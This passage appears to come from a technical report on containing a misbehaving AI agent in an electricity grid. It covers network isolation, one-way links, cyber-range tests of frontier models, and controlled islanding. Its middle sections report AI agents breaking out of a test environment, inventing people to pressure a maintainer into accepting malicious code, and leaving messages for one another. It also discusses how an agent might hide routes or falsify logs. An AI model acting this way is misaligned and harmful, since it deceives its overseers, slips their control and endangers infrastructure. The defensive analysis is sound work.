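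Staff also have to test the plan. ASD recommends isolating all vital systems together, because testing one system alone may miss dependencies. If engineers disconnect only the SCADA server, it may still get the time from a neighbouring server, which in turn gets it from the office. The test then succeeds, but the real cut fails because it also removes the connection to the office. ASD also advises keeping a printed copy of the plan, as staff may not be able to reach the shared drive after the cut.

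### One-way links at nuclear plants

Nuclear power plants are the strictest working example of this kind of separation. *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), is a draft of guidance that the agency finalised in 2023. It describes one way to comply with the cybersecurity rules, and plants may propose others.

The design has five security levels, numbered in the opposite direction from the Purdue model. Level 4 is the most protected and contains the safety and security systems. Data may flow from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2, but not back. The NRC prefers to enforce this with hardware, such as a data diode. Engineers in the plant's offices can then see readings from the reactor's systems but can't send commands to those systems over the network.

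NRC does not consider a diode sufficient by itself. An attacker could get around it through a supplier's product, a portable drive, a wireless connection or physical access to the equipment. Software updates are one such route, because staff still have to bring them in from outside. NRC calls for scanning each update for known malicious code and checking that nobody has altered it on the way. This scan would not recognise new code that an AI had written for the attack.

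The NRC wants plants to protect systems with no data connection as carefully as connected ones, because someone may plug in an infected drive or a diagnostic computer. Many off-the-shelf devices also have built-in communications, so a technician replacing a part can accidentally end a system's isolation.

A transmission company can copy only some of this, because its control room has to send commands to substations and plants across a region, while a reactor's safety systems can work without outside commands. The example company could still apply the one-way rule to its agent. An operator would then read the agent's proposed set-points and type in the ones that looked right. This would be slower, and a tired operator might approve everything.

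The nuclear rules may become looser. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* proposed replacing many detailed security requirements with performance goals. The proposal covers cybersecurity and would give plants more freedom to choose how they meet the goals.

### Checking that the network is still isolated

An isolated network can become connected again by accident. A technician may plug in a laptop that has a mobile connection, or an old setting may reopen a route when a router restarts. ASD therefore tells operators to check the isolation when they disconnect the network and to keep checking while it lasts.

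One way to check that the networks are separate is to read the routing tables, the lists each router uses to direct traffic. They should contain no route from the control network to the office network. This check is much easier if the company has assigned addresses systematically, so that staff can tell which network an address belongs to. Routers can also send a record of every change to a central log, which alerts staff when a forbidden route appears.

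Staff can also test the barrier by trying to connect across it from both sides. ASD recommends running such tests automatically and raising an alarm if a connection gets through. Monitoring traffic at key points may reveal connections that nobody thought to test.

All these checks depend on equipment that an AI might control. If the example company's agent had taken over a router inside the boundary, it could open a route and leave it out of the report. ASD advises managing network devices only from dedicated computers on a separate management network, which makes such a takeover harder. The company can also copy its logs through a data diode to a monitoring system that the agent can't reach. The agent could still send false entries, but it couldn't delete entries already copied.

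Staff can look for undocumented links by physical inspection, which does not rely on the routers' own reports. The NRC's guidance for nuclear plants describes a walkdown, in which staff start at a device and trace every connection to its end point. They also examine supporting systems such as power and ventilation. Where they can't follow a cable all the way, they may use an electronic test instead. The example company would start with the control centre and the five substations where the tie-lines end. A walkdown takes time, and its results are out of date once someone plugs in something new. Following the cables won't reveal a radio link, so staff also have to look for antennas and wireless modules.

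## How separated networks have held up against intruders and AI agents

Standards and official guides describe how a network boundary should work. Most of the evidence on whether boundaries hold comes from one famous attack on an isolated plant and from several events in 2026, when AI agents attacked test networks and, in two cases, targets outside them.

### Stuxnet crossed an air gap with human help

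Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The plant's control network had no internet connection, but people carried the program in, most likely on USB sticks or the laptops of outside engineers. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens kept showing normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that the plant had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. Most of these analysts attribute the program to the United States and Israel, which have never officially confirmed it.

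An air gap doesn't keep code out if people carry files across it, and almost every plant needs them to. Stuxnet also got out and spread far beyond Natanz, and by September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers. It is less clear that an AI could get out the same way. Stuxnet took up about half a megabyte, while the weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes, so nobody would carry them out by accident. They also need specialised processors to run. But a small program that the AI had written could still travel on a USB stick.

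Stuxnet is weak evidence of how often air gaps fail, because attempts that get stuck at a gap rarely become public. Its success would also be hard to repeat. Its makers had little control over the program once it had crossed the gap, so they had to study the plant's equipment beforehand and build their decisions into the code. An AI outside the example company's control network would face the same difficulty, but the company's own agent would not, because it already sends orders to the plants and sees how they respond.

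### From Cooling Tower to Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into without human help. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes its first two. "The Last Ones" requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" requires a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. A third range, "Zero Energy", followed in December 2026 and simulates a corporate network.

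| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
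| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Cooling Tower is the closest of the three to the example company's situation. Claude Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautioned that this doesn't necessarily mean the model is weak at attacking OT, because it got stuck on the ordinary office-type computers in front of the control system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got stuck at the same stage, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. So neither result shows much about how well the control system itself would have resisted an attack.

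The obstacle lasted about a month. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* confirms the three complete solutions in May and notes that they came from a later version of the same model. A company that reviews its defences only when a new model comes out could miss such an improvement. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Power companies replace equipment slowly, so a barrier that passes its test this year may be weak long before its planned replacement.

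Across the seven models in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance also kept rising as the agents used more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. An agent may therefore fail a run only because it had too little computing power.

Both early ranges were easy targets in some respects. They were small and undefended, the agent started with access to the network, and it faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. They also contained a weak path for the models to find, which Zero Energy did not. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's NCSC reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could discover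 a way in that nobody had put there.

GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the early end of a twelfth run to an unrelated infrastructure problem. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

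Three conditions made the task easier. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

These caveats offer more reassurance about criminals using a public chatbot than about an AI that has escaped control. Filters and other safeguards run by the developer may not apply to a model that has copied itself to other servers. The head start may also matter less, because the example company's agent would begin with its own access. The lack of defenders is the more serious limitation, since a company with people watching its network might have noticed the intrusion during those 15 hours. However, the quickest run took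 only 5 hours and 18 minutes, which would fit inside one night shift.

The NCSC responded in December with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus" for every organisation. According to Constantin, the agency told organisations to reassess their resilience now. The agency had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, so it had reason to take the result seriously.

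### Tests on industrial equipment

An intruder who has broken into a corporate network must still get from there to equipment such as circuit breakers. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm and defence contractor, tested whether its AI models could do this in a laboratory with industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. They found their way around unfamiliar systems, adapted when something blocked them and moved physical equipment.

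From a compromised point on the perimeter, the models took just over 16 minutes to reach the control network. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) gives the same time for both breaching the network and manipulating the equipment. Either way, that is too fast for a plan that assumes a threat will build over days. If staff at the example company worked through their five stages in order, an agent that fast could reach the control network before they had finished cutting off remote workers.

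Townsend calls the laboratory isolated, meaning separated from the outside world. Inside it, the models moved from the perimeter to the control network, so the two must have been connected. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), published by Booz Allen, urges the United States to speed up AI-driven cyber defence and offence, and the company sells services in both.

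The results matter partly because attackers' lack of expertise has protected industrial plants. The security company Kaspersky reviewed roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, and Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that only a handful reached the machinery. Those few differed mainly in whether the attackers understood the machinery well enough to break it. The makers of Stuxnet had to learn this for one particular plant.

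AI may now supply some of the know-how for such attacks. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that when the security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems, three produced a working plan in roughly 90% of attempts. The rest did much worse. Three others that the researchers counted as frontier models succeeded in 18% to 32% of attempts, and the best American open-weight model in 5%. Frenos has not named the models. It also gave them information about their targets and asked only for plans, so the study did not test whether they could get through a network boundary.

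An agent might disrupt a substation while exploring its network, even if it never took control, because, as Sabin notes, industrial devices can react badly to unexpected traffic.

### Agents that acted outside their tests

In the tests above, the agents attacked what the testers had asked them to attack. In July 2026, two groups of agents went further.

One incident happened at AISI itself, while seven models were attempting a cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

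The agents didn't breach any boundary in this case. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, and none tried to break out of the virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems. Some of the prompts contained an error that made the task look impossible by legitimate means, though AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

The incident is still relevant to air gaps because the agents tried to get what they wanted by persuading people. At Natanz, people unknowingly carried the program across the air gap. An AI that could write to the example company's engineers might give one of them a plausible reason to take a file into the control room. Human caution was enough in AISI's case, but the institute concedes the margin was sometimes narrow.

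The other incident was a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. In this case, a software boundary did fail. According to Booz Allen, a model found previously unknown vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another company's working network. OpenAI has said that Astra, then unreleased, was not involved.

In AISI's incident, agents also left messages for one another. One posted offers of collaboration on a public website, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Closing the direct connection between two AI systems is therefore not enough to keep them apart. If the example company's agent and a copy at a neighbouring company can both write to the same file server, they can communicate through it.

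The US government has so far responded with advice. In October 2026, CISA and the National Security Agency published guidance on securing the environments where developers test frontier models and on stopping models from escaping. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject, but developers don't have to follow it.

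### How far to trust a software boundary

This evidence can be read to mean that software boundaries can no longer be trusted against the most capable systems. Zero Energy is the strongest support for this reading, because specialists had built and reviewed the network and it still failed in all 23 completed runs by the two Astra models. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that this can also happen outside a range. OpenAI's own assessment also supports this reading. Under its rules, a model can reach the "Critical" level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said before releasing Astra that it could not rule out this level, and Constantin reports that it later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating.

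There is some evidence against going that far. In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on its own challenges. The model completed every simulated network attack, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with the 11 solved runs of Zero Energy. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", or the head start from the setup error may have made a large difference.

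The same model scored only 52% on evasion, barely more than its predecessor. If that carries over to real networks, defenders would have a fair chance of noticing it. In AISI's incident, the security team stopped every run within an hour of seeing unusual traffic on 28 July, but the agents had been acting on the open internet since 25 July. A general security monitor caught them, because nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself. A firewall that delays an agent for 15 hours does little good unless the company notices the attempt within that time.

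The other reading is that these networks were connected and mostly undefended, so the results are little evidence about physical separation. This reading is correct but incomplete. None of the tests put a physically separate network between the agent and its target. On AISI's ranges the agents started with access to the network, and in Booz Allen's laboratory they could reach the control network from the perimeter. The agents that broke into Hugging Face must also have had some network path to the outside, however well hidden, to reach the platform.

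The two readings are compatible because they concern different barriers. The evidence counts against the weaker end of ASD's ranking, where only the settings of a switch or firewall separate the networks. An agent that can find unknown flaws may be able to change those settings or get around them. It cannot send a packet through an unplugged cable, but that conclusion comes from physics, not from these experiments. Data diodes fall between these two kinds of barrier, and none of the tests appears to have included one.

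If the example company's agent is merely faulty, closing the conduit to its server in the firewall should stop its orders. If the agent is working against the company and is as capable as the Astra models, staff should assume that closing the conduit gains them only a few hours, and use that time to pull the cable.

### What a test of physical separation would need

Such a test would need real equipment. Many cyber ranges consist of virtual machines that may share a server, so an escape from one machine to another would not test an air gap. The testers would have to build two networks that share no active equipment. For a company like the one in the example, a small copy of the control centre and one substation would be enough, with simulated power plants to receive the set-points.

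NATO's annual Locked Shields exercise shows that this is possible on a larger scale. Computer Weekly reported that 16 teams in the 2026 exercise would defend real industrial control systems under live attack, and that their decisions would have an immediate physical effect on a national-scale model of a power grid. An AI test could reuse much of this set-up.

The test would also need people, since they are the main route left across an air gap. Staff would carry in software updates, plug in diagnostic laptops and take out log files, as they do in a real control room. Without them, the agent would almost certainly fail, and the testers would learn nothing about the weakness Stuxnet exploited. The staff should not know which files the agent has altered, or they will be more careful than usual.

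Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests now also need people who can detect and counter an attack, because AI has become too capable for simpler settings. They add that these tests cost much more and depend on the defenders' skill. AISI also plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

Testers would need to start some agents outside the control network, to see whether separation protects the plants from an AI elsewhere, and others on it, to see whether separation can confine an AI. Confinement is the harder case for the example company. Repeating each run with a cable between the two networks would show how much difference the gap itself makes. The runs would have to last for weeks, because an update that crosses the gap once a month gives the agent only one chance a month.

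The testers would also have to contain the experiment. If the agents could email the staff in the exercise, the testers would have to block mail from leaving the laboratory. Otherwise the agents might write to real engineers, much as AISI's agents wrote to real programmers.

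## Splitting a power grid into islands that can survive

Operators can try to stop a failure that is already spreading through the power lines with controlled islanding, a deliberate split of the grid. Disconnecting computer networks does not stop such a failure. Han and colleagues call controlled islanding a last resort and divide it into two decisions, when to split and where. Breakers need only a fraction of a second to open, but making those decisions is harder because an island with too little generation can collapse as completely as the grid it left.

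### When to split

If operators split the grid too early, customers lose power because of a disturbance the grid would have survived. If they wait too long, the generators fall out of step and the grid breaks up along boundaries nobody chose. Han and colleagues describe a "point of no return", after which only a split can prevent a collapse.

Researchers have tried several ways to recognise when splitting the grid is justified. One is a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to grid measurements. Another calculates a risk index for each possible boundary from precisely timed measurements at many substations. A method from 2020 uses only the relays at the generators, which detect when a generator is losing step with the rest. It doesn't need a wide-area data network, so it might still work if an AI were falsifying the data on that network.

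All these methods detect electrical instability, which an AI might not cause at first. If the example company's agent orders 300 MW too little power, the neighbours cover the difference and the generators stay in step. Staff would have to decide whether to split the grid based on other evidence, such as set-points missing from the agent's log. An automatic trigger would be faster, but it could split a healthy grid by mistake.

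### Which generators belong together

After a fault, generators speed up and slow down slightly relative to one another, a little like heavy weights joined by springs. The machines' inertia corresponds to the weight, and the electrical coupling through the lines corresponds to the springs. Strongly coupled generators move together as a block, while weak coupling between blocks lets them swing against each other. Engineers call generators that swing together coherent. They try to keep each coherent group in one island and avoid putting two groups in the same island, because the groups might pull each other out of step.

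The most common way to find the groups is slow coherency. A computer builds a matrix from the generators' inertia and electrical coupling, then uses it to calculate the grid's modes, the basic patterns in which the generators can swing. In the slowest modes, whole groups swing against each other. As Han and colleagues describe it, the algorithm starts with the two slowest modes and picks two reference generators that behave differently in them. It expresses every other generator's movement as a mixture of the two references' movements, then assigns the generator to the reference with the larger positive share. If any generator has no positive share, the algorithm adds a third mode and a third reference and starts again. It keeps adding one of each until every generator has a group.

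These groups come from a model of the grid in normal operation, and a real fault may change them. Newer methods therefore use measurements taken just after the fault. The survey *Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (2026) describes a test that compares generators in pairs. A Lyapunov exponent measures whether two motions converge or drift apart, so its sign helps show whether two generators are staying synchronized. One framework in the survey uses these comparisons to group the generators, then looks for the boundary that leaves the smallest imbalance. On a test grid with 39 nodes, it could find correct islanding plans within the short observation period after a fault.

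The groups often don't follow ownership boundaries. In *Generalized Spectral Clustering of Low-Inertia Power Networks*, Ogbonna and Anderson (2026) point out that the zones in grids such as PJM's follow historical ownership. They calculated zones for a 30-node test grid from its electrical behaviour, and disturbances stayed largely within the zone where they began. The example company's eight tie-lines mark the edge of its property, so they may be a poor place to split the grid. A better boundary might run through the company's area or include part of a neighbour's, which would require the neighbour's cooperation.

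### Choosing the lines

Once engineers know the groups, they can look for the best set of lines to open. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REGRID-QAOA*, state a common version of the problem. They treat the grid as a set of nodes, where power plants, customers and lines meet, and choose the islands that minimise

**the sum of |Pij| over all opened lines**

where Pij is the power flowing from node i to node j just before the split. The solution has to obey four main rules:

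- Every node belongs to exactly one island.
- Every island is connected, so that power can reach all of its nodes.
- Every island contains at least a minimum number of nodes with power plants and of nodes with customers.
- Coherent generators stay together, and different groups go to different islands.

Other methods minimise the imbalance left in each island, or the demand that operators would have to disconnect. The results can differ when power passes through an area on its way elsewhere. Suppose that on another day, five of the example company's tie-lines brought in 1,200 MW and the other three carried 300 MW out. Opening all eight would interrupt 1,500 MW of flow but leave a shortfall of only 900 MW.

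A large grid has too many possible splits to check them all. There are about 550 billion ways to divide even 40 nodes into two groups, although most break one of the rules. Jiang and colleagues ran part of the search on a quantum computer and matched the best solutions from a conventional solver on test grids of 9 to 57 nodes. Since the conventional solver could handle those grids too, the result doesn't yet show a practical advantage.

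They also acknowledge that the interrupted power flow is only a stand-in for what operators want, a working island. They therefore check afterwards that every island in each solution has a workable pattern of power flows, enough generating capacity for its demand, and enough reactive power. Reactive power is the part of the alternating current's power that does no useful work but supports the voltage.

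Han and colleagues simulate a successful split on the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard test grid with ten generators. A short circuit begins at 0.1 seconds and ends at 0.5 seconds, by which time the generators are falling out of step. At one second, the simulation opens five lines and divides the grid into three islands. The generators within each island then synchronise again, which they fail to do without the split.

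The split that interrupts the least power doesn't always produce the steadiest islands. *Optimal Splitting Sections Searching Method for Power Systems with Grid-Forming Wind Turbines* (2026) tests a method that avoids islands with too little inertia and looks for the lines where the fault has concentrated the most stress. On a modified version of the 39-node grid, its islands had steadier frequency and voltage than those from methods based on power flow or imbalance, but in some scenarios more customers lost power. An operator who expects further trouble inside the island, such as from an AI still active there, might reasonably accept the extra outages.

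### A recent algorithm, step by step

Most methods stop once the islands exist. Cheng and Clark (2026), in *Controlled Islanding and Reconnection with Stability Guarantees via Submodular Optimization*, also plan which islands to join up again. Their method deliberately gives up part of the network to save the rest, which makes it interesting for containment. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm starts with any valid plan. The plan assigns each node to an island, labels each island stable or unstable, and marks some of the cut lines for later reconnection.
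2. It gives the plan a cost of 2 points for each node in an unstable island and 1 point for each cut line, minus 0.7 points for each line it can reconnect. It adds a penalty if an island labelled stable fails a stability test on a sample of possible disturbances. The test uses a number that measures how far the island is from its normal state, and this number has to keep shrinking.
3. It tries small changes to the plan and keeps the best one if this lowers the cost by more than about 1%. It repeats this until no small change helps enough.
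4. It searches for a disturbance that the sample missed and that would make the plan fail. If it finds one, it adds it to the sample and returns to the search for a cheaper plan.
5. It stops when it can't find any such disturbance. Operators could then open the lines, wait for the stable islands to settle and reconnect the marked lines.

In an example with 30 nodes and 82 lines, the algorithm separated two stable islands from an unstable one and reconnected the stable pair through a single line. Cheng and Clark then tried ten sets of faults on the same network. Every final plan passed a separate stability check, but the calculations took between 342 and 1,458 seconds on a laptop. They also replaced the search in the third step with a standard solver, which was faster on all four network sizes they tried. The solver found cheaper plans on two of them and equally cheap ones on the other two.

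This is much too slow once a grid has begun to fail, although a company could prepare plans in advance for the most likely cases. The test networks were also random graphs with simplified equations, not power grids, and Cheng and Clark leave the problem of keeping generators synchronised for later work.

*Controlled Islanding Solution for Large-Scale Power Systems* (Kyriacou et al., 2018) presents one faster method, and its simulations suggest that the method can find a plan for a large grid in real time. Operators can also forbid it to open particular lines, so the example company could exclude any line whose breakers it no longer trusted.

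### How fast the frequency changes

Whether an island survives depends heavily on its first few seconds. The initial rate at which its frequency changes is

**f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)**

where

- f0 is the normal frequency, here 50 Hz;
- ΔP is the difference between supply and demand, in megawatts;
- H is the inertia constant, in seconds, which is how long the running machines could deliver their full rated power from the energy in their rotation alone;
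- S is the combined rating of those machines, in megavolt-amperes.

The formula follows from the swing equation, which describes how a generator's rotor speeds up or slows down. *A Comparative Study on Frequency-Constrained Unit Commitment Approaches in Island Power Systems* (2025) gives the equation with an extra term for damping, which grows as the frequency moves away from normal. That term is zero at the first instant because the frequency hasn't moved yet.

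For the example company, S is 6,000 MVA. If H is 4 seconds, the machines store 24,000 megawatt-seconds of energy. Opening all eight tie-lines removes 900 MW of imports, so the frequency falls at 50 × 900 / (2 × 4 × 6,000), or about 0.94 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would drop from 50 to 49 Hz in about 1.1 seconds.

| What happens | Shortfall | H | Initial rate of fall | Time from 50 to 49 Hz with no response |
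|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight tie-lines open | 900 MW | 4 s | 0.94 Hz per second | 1.1 s |
| The same, with half the inertia | 900 MW | 2 s | 1.9 Hz per second | 0.5 s |
| A better-balanced boundary | 200 MW | 4 s | 0.2 Hz per second | 4.8 s |

Inertia falls when wind and solar farms replace conventional plants, because most of these farms connect through power electronics that don't add inertia. Some newer farms use grid-forming controls, which imitate a spinning machine.

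The company could get the better-balanced boundary by leaving out a city on the edge of its area. Suppose the city uses 700 MW, has no power plants and can get all its electricity from the neighbouring grid. The rest of the area would need 5,300 MW and produce 5,100 MW. The company would have to open different lines and prepare their breakers in advance, but it would have more than four times as long to respond.

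Europe's grid operators have studied such splits on a much larger scale. ENTSO-E's *Project Inertia Phase II* (2023) calculated the initial rate of frequency change for many ways of dividing continental Europe in two, and found large numbers of splits in which one or both halves exceeded ENTSO-E's limit of 1 Hz per second. ENTSO-E's *Project Inertia* (2025) warns that a total blackout could follow if both halves exceed it. The example company would stay just under the limit with H at 4 seconds, but would exceed it with H below 3.75 seconds.

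ENTSO-E found no need for a minimum level of inertia as long as continental Europe remains interconnected. But *Project Inertia phase II* (Moreira, 2024), which looked at splits, reached the preliminary conclusion that operators have to keep inertia above a certain limit. A company that wants to be able to separate therefore has to pay for inertia that it doesn't need on an ordinary day.

### Reserves, load shedding and too much power

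The formula gives the initial rate at which the frequency changes, which is also the fastest. ENTSO-E's *System Defence Plan* (2022) includes several responses that slow the fall. Power plants with spare capacity raise their output automatically, and direct-current links can bring in more power from other grids. Some industrial customers have agreed to let the operator interrupt their supply. Demand also falls a little by itself, because many motors use less power when the frequency drops.

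An island has only the reserves inside its boundary, and ordinary reserves are too slow for a shortfall of 900 MW. The first reserves in continental Europe have up to 30 seconds to respond fully, but the example company's frequency would fall to 49 Hz in just over a second. Batteries can react in a fraction of a second if they have charge left and are set up to do so. According to ENTSO-E, the defence plan for the interconnected grid is reliable for imbalances of up to 5% of total demand, whereas the company's shortfall would be 15%.

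Automatic load shedding has to cover most of the difference. Relays at substations measure the frequency and disconnect groups of customers when it falls below set thresholds. The first threshold is normally 49 Hz in continental Europe. Suppose the company's relays disconnect 300 MW at each of 49, 48.8 and 48.6 Hz. Each step reduces the shortfall, so the frequency falls more slowly. If the relays acted instantly and nothing else responded, the frequency would stop falling after about two seconds, at 48.6 Hz. That is above the 47.5 Hz at which plants disconnect, but 900 MW of customers would have lost power, and the operators would still have to bring the frequency back to 50 Hz.

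Real relays and breakers take time to act. If each step took 0.2 seconds and H were only 2 seconds, the frequency would already have fallen to about 48.6 Hz by the time the first customers lost power. By then, the relays for the second step would also have started. With many steps, these delays can disconnect more customers than necessary.

Britain had to use load shedding on 9 August 2019, after lightning struck a transmission line. *Optimal Splitting Sections Searching Method for Power Systems with Grid-Forming Wind Turbines* recounts that an offshore wind farm and a gas-fired power plant dropped out almost together, removing 1,378 MW when the grid had about 1,000 MW in reserve. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and load shedding cut off more than a million customers. This protected the rest of the grid, but Britain did not face an opponent who could switch off another plant.

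An island can also have too much power. On a night when the company's customers drew only 4,200 MW while its plants produced 5,100 MW, opening the tie-lines would leave a surplus of 900 MW. With the same machines running, the frequency would rise at 0.94 Hz per second and reach 51.5 Hz in 1.6 seconds. Plants can reduce their output automatically as the frequency rises, but steam turbines take time to do so. Operators can also arrange for chosen plants to disconnect immediately, but if too many do, the surplus becomes a shortage and load shedding begins.

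### An AI inside the island

Controlled islanding is designed to stop dangers that spread through power lines. Opening the tie-lines between islands leaves the data links working, so an AI could still send orders through them.

Those orders also have more effect in an island. Suppose the example company belongs to a synchronous grid whose machines have a combined rating of 300,000 MVA, with the same inertia constant of 4 seconds. If an AI switches off a 500 MW plant while the company is connected, the frequency starts to fall at about 0.01 Hz per second, which gives reserves across the whole grid plenty of time to respond. If the AI does the same after the company has become an island, the frequency starts to fall at about 0.5 Hz per second, 50 times as fast, and only local reserves can help.

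ENTSO-E uses the sudden loss of 3,000 MW as the standard incident that continental Europe must be able to withstand. In the company's island, losing 60 MW would move the frequency as quickly as losing 3,000 MW in the 300,000 MVA grid. An AI that controlled one medium-sized plant could therefore threaten the island, though it could hardly disturb the large grid. Changing a set-point has a slower effect than opening a breaker because the plant needs time to change its output. But an AI could change many set-points at once, and repeated changes would use up the island's reserves.

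Research on islanding has paid little attention to opponents who can react. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Controlled Islanding in the Presence of Adversaries*, Niu, Sahabandu and colleagues (2021) note that earlier methods assume the operator has already detected the disturbance and that the disturbance won't change. The paper models a game in which the operator commits to a plan first. The attacker then studies the plan, takes over a limited number of substations and opens lines there to cause as much disruption as possible. The operator can choose at random among several islanding plans, so that the attacker knows the probability of each plan but not which one the operator will use.

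Niu and colleagues compared this approach, which plans for an attacker, with ordinary islanding on test grids of 9 to 118 nodes. It did better in about 44% of cases and interrupted 12.27 MW less on average. They assume the operator sees the whole grid perfectly, but an AI with access to SCADA could falsify the readings. Their attacker can open lines, but an AI might also change the output of plants or close breakers that the operator has just opened.

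The compromised plants may also be too spread out to isolate together. Grouping methods sort generators by how they swing, not by who controls them. If an AI controls every plant that uses a certain supplier's software, those plants may be scattered among all the islands. Cheng and Clark's approach of giving up one unstable part works only if the compromised plants are close enough together for a boundary to enclose them.

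Islanding is therefore most useful when an electrical failure is already spreading and the AI can't reach the power plants in the area operators want to save. In most other cases, operators should cut network connections first.

The company's staff could close the conduit to the agent's server, unplug the cable and correct the plants' set-points while the tie-lines still supplied 900 MW. After that, they might not need to split the grid. If they opened the tie-lines first, the agent would have 50 times as much effect on the frequency until they found the right cable.

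If plants are already dropping out or the neighbouring grids are collapsing, operators can't wait and should make both cuts together. The network cut should leave the control room's links to plants and substations in place if staff can trust them, because an island with a 900 MW shortfall needs close control in its first minutes.

### Microgrids

The smallest islands are microgrids, which have their own power sources and customers and can run connected to the main grid or alone. One might supply a hospital or a military base from solar panels and batteries. The example company could build one around its control centre, so staff would still have power if the larger island failed.

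*A Connectively Stable and Robust Distributed Frequency and Voltage Control Scheme* (Al-Karsani, Khanbaghi and Zečević, 2025) describes three layers of control in such systems. In the fastest, each battery or other source measures the local frequency and adjusts its output within seconds, without messages from elsewhere. The second layer returns frequency and voltage to normal within seconds to minutes, often using data exchanged between the sources. The third plans energy use over minutes to hours.

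An AI could interfere through the data exchange in the second layer, for example by sending false readings. Al-Karsani and colleagues designed a version of this layer to withstand disturbances in the equipment and the data links. In a simulation of three linked microgrids with five power sources, their design kept frequency and voltage closer to normal than the methods they compared it with. They note that running such networks as islands is still in research and development.

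If staff cut the data links between a single microgrid's power sources, it can fall back on its fastest layer of control. The frequency will then settle slightly above or below 50 Hz, which most equipment can tolerate. An AI outside the microgrid could no longer send it orders, but a hospital running on it would have power only as long as the batteries and solar panels met its demand.

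## What happened when grids split by accident

Since 2003, several large grids have split by accident. Relays opened the lines within seconds or minutes, along boundaries that nobody had chosen. Some of the islands ran until operators reconnected them, while others lost power. Investigators later worked out what had happened on each side.

### Europe in 2006 and 2021

At 21:38 on 4 November 2006, the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a high-voltage line so that a cruise ship could pass beneath it. The power shifted to other lines, and by 22:07 the load on one of them, which led into the neighbouring operator RWE's area, had set off an alarm. According to EPRG (2024), the energy policy research group at the University of Cambridge, E.ON's dispatchers didn't know that the two companies used different protection settings on that line. Without running a simulation, the dispatchers coupled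 a busbar, one of the heavy conductors that join lines inside a substation. They expected this to reduce the current by 80 amperes, but it rose by 67 amperes and the line tripped.

Other lines followed, and the grid broke into three islands, according to the *Interim Report* (2006) by UCTE, the association that preceded ENTSO-E. The western island was short of about 8,900 MW, or 5% of its demand, and its frequency fell to 49 Hz. Relays disconnected customers using about 17,000 MW, nearly twice the original shortfall, partly because many power plants had also dropped out. More than 15 million households lost power, but Modern Power Systems reports that reserves and load shedding brought the frequency back to normal within about 20 minutes. The small south-eastern island was short of less than 1,000 MW and had little trouble.

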